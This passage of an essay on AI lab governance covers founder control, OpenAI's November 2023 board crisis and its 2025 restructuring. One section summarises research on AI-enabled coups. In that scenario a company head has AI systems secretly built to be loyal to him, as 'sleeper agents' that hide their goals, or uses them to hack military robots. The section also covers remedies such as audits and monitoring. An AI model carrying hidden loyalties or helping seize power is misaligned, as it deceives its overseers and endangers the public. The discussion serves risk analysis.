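| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 | −13.8 |

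These figures are good evidence that founder control does not usually ruin stockholders, but much weaker evidence that it makes companies do better. Founders with the most promising companies can bargain for the most votes, so their companies may have been better to begin with. Outside technology, dual-class companies did less than two points better against similar companies, which suggests that unequal voting does not have a large benefit of its own. A few enormous successes can also pull up an average. And the two groups of technology companies come from different periods. By Ritter's counts, about 41% of the dual-class ones went public in 2017 or later, compared with about 6% of the single-class ones.

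Another problem is that the buyers knew about the votes when they bought their shares. If they expected a founder to waste money, they would have paid less, and their returns could still have looked good.

Even a perfect study of returns would not settle the question for a lab with a public mission, because returns measure only how stockholders fared. Beacon's returns might be higher if it skipped its six months of testing, even if the model then harmed people who had no claim against the company. If the tests prevented that harm, the $10 million would still count against the founder in the study.

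The figures show that companies can raise money from the public while denying it control. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that big investors have fought dual-class stock for years, but the companies most investors want to own are especially likely to use it. A lab that many investors want to own therefore has some choice about who gets the votes.

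### When the founder is wrong

If the chief executive is a founder with most of the votes, the other stockholders cannot elect directors who would replace him or her. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general vote, though a trust elects most of the board. According to Lichtenberg, the company warned in its IPO filing that buyers of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

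Good intentions at the start are not enough, because a founder may change while still in control. Suppose, for illustration, that a trustworthy founder has a 2% chance each year of becoming untrustworthy. The chance of this happening within 20 years is about 33%. The damage then lasts until other people notice and remove the founder or, if they have no power to do that, for as long as the founder wants to stay. The yearly risk may also rise as the company becomes more powerful, since the founder has more to gain from keeping control and fewer people dare to disagree with the founder. Brockman and Sutskever had this worry about Musk.

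If a mission depends on one person's character, that person's grudges, other businesses and lapses of judgment can also harm it. Jackson (2026) writes in *A New Economy?* that Meta, Tesla and OpenAI look more like "personal fiefdoms" than bureaucracies, and that their leaders rule them, sometimes arbitrarily. That description doesn't fit OpenAI's legal structure, but a chief executive can dominate a company without voting control.

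### What advanced AI adds

So far, even a founder with every vote has needed employees, as Musk would have if he had gained control of OpenAI's proposed for-profit in 2017. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures also need people to take part, and have served people's interests for that reason. Once AI can do the work better or more cheaply, it argues, they will have less reason to serve those interests. Inside a company, formal control would then become more important, because staff could no longer block an order by refusing to carry it out.

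*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes this idea to its extreme. It considers AI systems that are better than the best human experts at the skills that matter most for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The three think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup with such systems. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, also discussed the paper in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

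Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight and officials have to carry out orders, and if enough of them refuse, the dictator falls. AI could remove this limit by letting a leader replace these people with systems that obey only him or her. If the public went on strike in protest, AI could replace the strikers too.

The head of an AI company might be able to build personal loyalty into systems that an army later uses. Once AI does most of a lab's research, the chief executive could order the AIs doing it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her, and no other human would need to know. These systems would appear to serve the law and the public while advancing the chief executive's interests. They would build the same loyalty into the systems they designed, including some that the military later adopted. Davidson,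 Finnveden and Hadshar note that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

A chief executive could also restrict the most capable systems to a small circle, perhaps citing security. With millions of copies of those systems at work, the circle might develop new weapons without any human engineers who could raise the alarm, or hack into the military's existing robots and drones. It might not need to control most of the armed forces. Some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions because the plotters stopped other forces from intervening.

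This route requires one company to get well ahead of everyone else. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But she thinks a lead of a few months could become a huge gap if AI greatly accelerates AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that if economic growth keeps speeding up, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same growth path.

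If two labs follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But if the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader's advantage grows even though the follower never slows down. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable after 12 months, twice as capable after 18 months, and nearly five times as capable after 22 and a half months.

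### Could a government stop the company?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post linked from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future, provided that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. These numbers come from gut estimates and a simple model, so the reason behind them matters more than the figures. The main obstacle for a company is the government of its own country, which could notice the growing threat and would have the power to act against it.

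Companies are far from rivalling states today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

Cotra expects police forces and armies to increasingly need AI to defend against other AI. If one company's systems were vastly better than all others, the government might have to rely on them for protection against that same company. If the company had trained them to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would have no independent way to stop it. So the disagreement is largely about timing, and about whether a government would notice the danger and act before it became dependent. A government could well act in time,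 but an 8% chance of a company's leader taking control of the future would still be far too high.

A founder might also gain this kind of power without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future United States in which voters still elect whoever offers them the nicest material benefits. A small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment behind the scenes and shapes what people believe, and people go along with it because they are getting rich.

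### Remedies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want audits for secret loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring of how people use them, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. They say these measures must be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. A powerful leader could remove many of them later, though not government oversight or terms of service enforced by the technology itself. They also argue that today's leaders have good reason to agree to such limits, because none of them knows who would otherwise end up in control.

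Cotra suggests two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep its best systems to itself. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. A third party would need to check that companies complied with both. She is less keen on keeping several companies level, because a tighter race would leave less time to make the systems safe.

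These remedies would do little at a founder-controlled company that applied them to itself, because directors who owed their seats to the founder could choose the auditor and decide what to do about the findings. Training AI to obey the law should stop a model from helping with a coup, but not from helping a founder with most of the votes replace a critical board, which is legal. The sales rule relies less on the founder's honesty, since customers would notice if they couldn't buy the model, but it would give more people access to very capable systems sooner.

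### Is anyone else easier to remove?

If the objection to founder control is that nobody can remove the founder, any alternative should also be judged on whether someone can remove the controller. What the people with that power would know also matters.

A nonprofit board that chooses its own members is a reasonable check on a chief executive. The directors can demand information from the company, although much of it will come from the chief executive they are supposed to supervise. There is much less of a check on the board itself, because although it can remove a single director who goes wrong, nobody outside can normally replace the majority.

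Dispersed stockholders can vote out directors, and other investors can replace these stockholders by buying their shares. But stockholders see the company's accounts and public statements, not worrying test results that the company has kept private, and someone who owns a thousandth of the company has little reason to investigate. They would also be more likely to remove a leader for losing money than for risking other people's safety.

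Employees know the most about what the company is doing, and they might notice a hidden project or a skipped test months before a director did. But if they elected the board, the chief executive would have a say over who could vote, because management hires and fires employees. Many employees also own shares and would lose money from a delay. If AI replaced most of the staff, the remaining voters could be a small group that the chief executive had chosen to keep.

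Voters can remove a government without owning any shares, but they have to wait for an election, and officials could keep the most important information about an AI project secret. A government also already has an army and a police force, which helps explain why heads of government account for most of the risk in nonplus's estimate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system, and warns that any such group could escape political checks. In a comment on Cotra's post, Linch thought that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it had its own dangers.

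Government is more attractive as an outside check than as an owner. A regulator that could inspect a lab and halt a release would not need to run the lab, and the lab's leaders would not control the regulator. Someone or some group would still have to control the company's votes, but a bad choice would do less harm.

### What the labs' leaders say

In a podcast interview in August 2026, Altman worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and that nobody else would have a say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in ...*). "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He thought that fear of AI escaping human control could also lead to concentrated power, because frightened people might want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

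Wheatley took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for more government regulation and warned about powerful models falling into the wrong hands. Amodei's approach would give the state more power over AI companies, including his own. Altman wants society's choices to steer AI, but Wheatley's account of the interview doesn't include any way for the public to overrule a company that disagrees.

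Altman and Amodei have both accepted some limits on their power. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors who can dismiss Altman, and Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors who can dismiss Amodei. But the public chooses neither the foundation's directors nor the trustees. OpenAI also keeps its most powerful models closed, so a small number of people decide who can use them. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep their majority of the general vote, because it comes from a separate share with no claim on profits.

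On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a commitment at the White House that they called "morally binding". Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority would receive the reports or be able to impose sanctions.

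## Can a nonprofit board remove a chief executive the company depends on?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not keep him out because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the executive they had chosen to replace him joined the effort to bring him back.

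### Four votes out of six

Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sat on the board, with Brockman as chair. The other three directors did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

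OpenAI's bylaws let the board dismiss any officer without cause, and a majority of directors could also remove a fellow director without warning. Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors didn't need anyone's consent, including that of Microsoft, the company's largest investor.

But they did need four votes. Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023. Had they stayed, the board would have had nine members, and Sutskever and the three independent directors would have been one vote short of a majority. Testifying under oath in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever agreed that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had considered proposing Altman's removal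 for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible.

### The case against Altman

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo of evidence. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

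The board told the public much less. It announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) lists some that emerged later: alleged lies or omissions about OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership of its start-up fund, and the release of products such as ChatGPT.

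Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley were both witnesses at the trial. According to Bloomberg, former directors testified that they removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Toner said that Murati's and Sutskever's complaints had added significantly to concerns the board already had.

Murati gave the most specific evidence about safety. Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. She also testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology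 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

Altman disputed the conclusion. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed part of the conflict to "misunderstandings". Murati described her criticisms as "completely management related". She had given Altman a written list of them in September 2022, complaining of "constant panic" and asking him to raise problems with her directly.

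The memo was weaker than its length suggests because Sutskever had not checked some of its claims with the people involved. One section covered what appears to be the same safety-review episode, but he never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He testified that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He had also written that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check with Lightcap.

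The charges may still have been true, and Murati had witnessed much of what she reported. But the directors were about to dismiss the head of a company worth more than $80 billion, and Sutskever knew of no discussion among them about interviewing the other people named in the memo. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

### Five days in November

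On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day, minutes before the change took effect. In their announcement, they promised a formal search for a permanent successor and called Murati "uniquely qualified" because she already led research, product and safety. They also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) also reported that three researchers had left, including Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

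By Saturday the board was discussing both Altman's return and a merger with Anthropic, which would have given it an experienced management team at once. Sutskever testified that the merger would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, though he did not know which side had approached the other. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive, though this is one participant's memory two years later. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side.

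Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Murati planned to rehire them, but the directors decided against it. Their statement said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, and Murati refused to sign it. They then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, after two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts over about 14 hours that night. She described Shear as "rando twitch guy" and told Altman that the directors had explained to her "why you can't be ceo".

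On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologised. Meanwhile, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign".

Shear did not give the board much support either. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* records that he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and he accepted an investigation into his conduct. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the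 economist Larry Summers joined as a director.

### Why the decision did not hold

OpenAI had about 770 employees. Field says more than 750 of them signed the letter, while the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) gives a figure of over 700. Even 700 would be 91% of the staff. Nobody knows how many would have left. Once most of your colleagues have signed, adding your name carries little risk and refusing may be awkward. But losing just a few dozen of the researchers who trained the models would have been enough to put the board in trouble.

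Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the threat believable by offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI. California Insider reports that by Saturday he had lawyers drawing up the papers for a company to house them. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified to an estimated cost of nearly $25 billion, while *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. Either way, Microsoft was prepared to spend about a third of what OpenAI was then worth to hire its employees.

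Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He said he wanted to stop the staff from going to Google, to Musk's company xAI or to a new company of Altman's. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. His denial may be true, but it doesn't settle how much pressure Microsoft applied. Even without a demand, the directors could see from Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff what would happen if they refused to reinstate Altman.

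Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their shares to investors at a valuation above $80 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* estimated that key employees each held shares worth more than $10 million and assumed that the dismissal had ended the sale. Plans for the sale resumed once Altman returned. Staff therefore had a strong financial reason to want him back, but we can't tell how many acted on it, and some probably just thought he was good at his job. Their letter doesn't settle the question, because people would complain about the process and the damage to the company's mission whether or not they were also worried about their shares.

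Of the things the board could have controlled, the lack of a committed successor hurt it most. According to Toner's testimony, Murati told the directors that she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati had to help by telling her team that her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision, but Murati didn't tell them. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". The board had announced its "utmost confidence" in Murati on Friday, apparently without settling what she would say to the staff on Monday.

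At a conference in June 2026, Murati said she had realised that dismissing Altman could be catastrophic for OpenAI and felt she had to act fast. She thought the company would probably have collapsed otherwise. That is a reasonable defence of bringing Altman back, but it doesn't explain why she hid her part in his dismissal from her colleagues.

Her silence made the board's thin explanation even less persuasive. Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors, and suspected "jealousies". The directors may have been vague to protect the people who had complained, or on their lawyers' advice. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation with no details, and two of the main sources for that accusation had just signed a letter against the board.

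The directors had not seen any of this coming. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 the new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings the following March. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had dismissed him on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. They believed this would ease management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company.

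The review did not clear Altman as fully as people often assume. It found that his conduct did not require dismissal, which leaves open whether dismissal was a sensible choice. WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November, which said Altman had not been candid, accurately described the board's reasons. The published summary does not state whether he had been candid.

WilmerHale's summary found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, which is hard to reconcile with the testimony, where Murati's most serious allegation was about a safety review. Both could be true if the directors didn't think any particular product was dangerous but didn't trust what Altman told them about how OpenAI checked its products. The full report might settle this, but OpenAI did not publish it (OODA Loop, 2024).

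The committee was itself in an awkward position because Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back, and finding against him would have risked a second revolt. This is not evidence that they were biased, and Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, said he had no reason to doubt their independence. But their position makes publishing the lawyers' findings more important, since outsiders have to take the committee's word for them. Toner and McCauley wished the new board well in a joint statement. They added that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024).

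After the review, the board unanimously endorsed Altman and Brockman as OpenAI's leaders, although D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman four months earlier. Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. Such a hotline might have brought complaints like Murati's to the directors earlier and from more people.

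Microsoft pushed for a place on the board after the crisis and gained an observer's seat, which let it attend meetings without voting. It gave up the seat in July 2024, citing "significant progress", according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). By the end of that year, both Sutskever and Murati had left OpenAI, and each has since started an AI company.

### Was the nonprofit's control ever real?

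One view of these events is that the nonprofit's control existed only on paper and disappeared as soon as the directors used it against people with money. The best evidence for this is how the new directors were chosen. GeekWire describes a text thread from that November in which Altman, Nadella and other Microsoft executives discussed candidates for the board. Scott responded "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud. Nadella also objected to her and to the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it. Even so, Altman, who had been dismissed, and Microsoft, an investor with no votes, were helping to choose the people who would supervise Altman.

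But the old directors won concessions when they gave way. Altman lost his board seat for almost four months and submitted to an investigation, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board. He would not have needed to concede anything if they had had no real control.

The directors could also have refused to resign. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still held three of the four votes. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever recalled that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit director can coherently hold that view, though it sounds reckless and Sutskever disagreed with it. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's charitable purpose, and a charity should be willing to close a subsidiary that does more harm than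 good.

Destroying OpenAI would not have stopped its work, because the staff would have carried on at Microsoft, whose directors have no duty to OpenAI's mission. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said. The board had real formal control, but that control was much less useful once another company could take in the staff and technology. The board could have ended OpenAI, but it could not have removed Altman and kept the staff and technology under a mission-bound organisation, which was presumably what it wanted.

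Another explanation is that this board carried out a defensible decision badly. I find this more convincing as an account of why it lost so quickly. The directors lost Murati, their interim chief executive, over the weekend and Sutskever, one of their own four votes, on Monday. Neither was an investor, and better preparation might have kept both. It's much less clear that this would have been enough, because the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have been there, and Altman would have been just as popular.

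Some people think instead that staff and partners acted as a legitimate check on directors whom nobody else could remove. This view has some merit, because employees knew the company well, and when nine in ten of them object to a decision, a board ought to ask whether it has made a mistake. The press also had little sympathy for the board. Fortune (2023) called its members "coup plotters", although they had used a power that the bylaws gave them.

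However, the staff knew the company much better than the evidence. Most had not seen the memo, and Murati had not told them about her part in it. They also stood to gain financially from Altman's return. More importantly, the same pressure would have worked just as well if the directors had been right. Suppose the directors had found proof that Altman was hiding a dangerous test result, but could not publish it without exposing the employee who told them. The staff would have had the same shares, the same offer from Microsoft, and just as little information. Their revolt shows that the board could not govern without them, but it is weak evidence that the board was wrong.

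### What a board would need to have ready

A board that wanted to use this power again would first need to check the evidence itself. WilmerHale's inquiry took three months, and no board could keep one that size secret from a chief executive. But the directors could have had a lawyer spend a week interviewing the few people named in Sutskever's memo. Or they could have suspended Altman while outside lawyers investigated openly. The staff might still have revolted, but a request to wait for an answer is easier to accept than a final decision with no reasons.

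The directors would also need a successor who had read the evidence, agreed to serve and promised to defend the decision in front of the staff. Murati's condition about legitimacy was a warning that she might not do this. If the directors had asked her to commit before they signed anything and she had refused, they would have known to find someone else or delay. A board that intends to dismiss someone can delay because it chooses the date.

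The directors could also have protected the employees' share sale, either by waiting until it was complete or by getting the buyers to confirm that it would go ahead without Altman. Waiting is safer because it does not involve telling anyone. It would be a poor option if the chief executive were doing something dangerous in the meantime, but the concerns WilmerHale described did not require action that Friday.

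Nadella thought a director should have contacted him beforehand. A call an hour before the announcement would have been polite but would not have changed Microsoft's interests. To weaken the threat of a mass move to Microsoft, OpenAI would have had to negotiate years earlier, when Microsoft was investing, for limits on Microsoft hiring OpenAI's staff and using its technology if the lab collapsed. Microsoft might well have refused or asked for better terms in return. Even with such limits, employees could have resigned, so the directors would still have had to decide before the dismissal how many departures they would accept.

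## Who controls OpenAI's for-profit company now?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board dismissed Altman in 2023, appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company and can remove them. A committee of the Foundation's board can also stop the company from releasing an AI model. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation's board is mostly supervising its own members.

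The nonprofit nearly lost control of the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts that news broke in September 2024 of Altman's plan to take control away from the nonprofit's board. That December, OpenAI published a proposal for a public benefit corporation to run the business and for the nonprofit to become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk. That May, OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general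 of both states.

### Who owns how much

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, and its investors exchanged their capped claims for uncapped ordinary shares.

| Holder | Before | At closing | Value at closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 49% of a subsidiary | About 27% | $135 billion |
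| Staff and other investors | Capped shares of profit | 47% | About $235 billion |

Any shares that OpenAI has sold to new investors since the closing will have reduced all three percentages.

The Foundation got a much larger stake but gave up its right to the profits above the caps. That right could have been worth far more than the stake if OpenAI became the most valuable company in history. If the caps had allowed investors and staff to take out $2 trillion in total, and OpenAI ended up worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $8 trillion under the old terms, compared with $2.6 trillion from a 26% stake. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whom Transformer cites, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

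OpenAI replies that the nonprofit's board had help from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. It also says the warrant could make the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get, so outsiders can't work out whether the nonprofit got a good price.

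Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public might need caution. This seems overstated. OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, and delaying a model by a few months in 2026 would not necessarily lower the share price in 2040.

The Foundation's ordinary shares are a bigger temptation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It gave away about $41 million that year. By September 2026, its stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Nearly all the wealth of the largest US charity is therefore in shares of the company it is supposed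 to restrain. If its committee blocked a release and the company's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion.

### Can other stockholders overrule the Foundation?

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N common stock, which only it holds, rather than through its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps the Class N stock. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as sole.

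The missing word matters because stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain, citing Article V of the company's charter, says other stockholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12-month period.

The other stockholders would find it hard to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. If every ordinary share has one vote, they had 74% of the votes at closing and would have needed nine-tenths of those to reach two-thirds of the total. Microsoft could have blocked a removal by abstaining, since the staff and other investors had only 47%. On a board of nine, the other stockholders could remove three directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors couldn't install their own. They could still punish a director for putting the mission first, which might make the others more cautious.

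OpenAI Group can't rewrite its charter to take away the Foundation's power without the Foundation's consent. It needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock, or to change its charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly hurt the Foundation as the holder of that stock. It also needs approval to create new shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some uses of Class B common stock, such as paying for acquisitions. The Foundation can also veto changes to the company's mission and governance guidelines, and a sale of the company or its material assets. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to surrender the Class N stock.

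The nonprofit had more control before the restructuring, when its board could decide anything the company did. OpenAI Group's own directors now run the business, and on most questions they can balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. If the nonprofit objected to a Pentagon contract, it could cancel it only if safety or security was at stake. Otherwise, it would have to replace the directors who had agreed to it. Not For Private Gain calls this a "significant downgrade", although it considers the outcome much better than the December 2024 plan.

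The nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI technologies, and Microsoft's rights did not extend to them. Transformer reports that under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach human level, and an independent panel must verify any announcement that OpenAI has built AGI. If a future board fired its chief executive and the staff again threatened to leave for Microsoft, Microsoft would already have years of rights to the technology they had worked on. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, uses the term "superstakeholders" for partners and employees who have this kind of leverage over a lab and a large stake in its profits.

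### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI made about 20 commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in return for their not objecting to the restructuring. The lists for the two states are nearly the same.

OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only that mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. If six more months of testing would cost the company $10 billion in sales, the directors must ignore that loss when they decide whether the testing is necessary. The Foundation is also a stockholder, so its losses shouldn't count either.

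How much this rule matters depends on which decisions it covers. It clearly covers releasing a model but might not cover lobbying against a safety law, and Not For Private Gain regrets that it does not explicitly include lobbying. In its later assessment, the coalition adds that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole organisation develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions, but neither party has published the contract.

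Management normally decides first whether a model is safe enough to release, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates makes management's final decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee can then overrule that decision.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all its board meetings as an observer. He receives the information its directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about AI safety and security. At least one other Foundation director had to be off the company's board by late October 2026.

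The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock. California also gets notice of any plan to move either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a deal at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum doesn't give the state a veto, so an attorney general who objected would need another legal ground to stop the deal.

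OpenAI Group must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter. It adopted the OpenAI Charter, written in 2018, as its guiding principles. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation, which sets the company's legal rules.

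### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation's board consisted of Altman, Kolter, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. All of them except Kolter also became directors of OpenAI Group. Adding the appointments of 2026, and assuming that nobody has left, gives these totals:

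| Date | Foundation directors | OpenAI Group directors | On both boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
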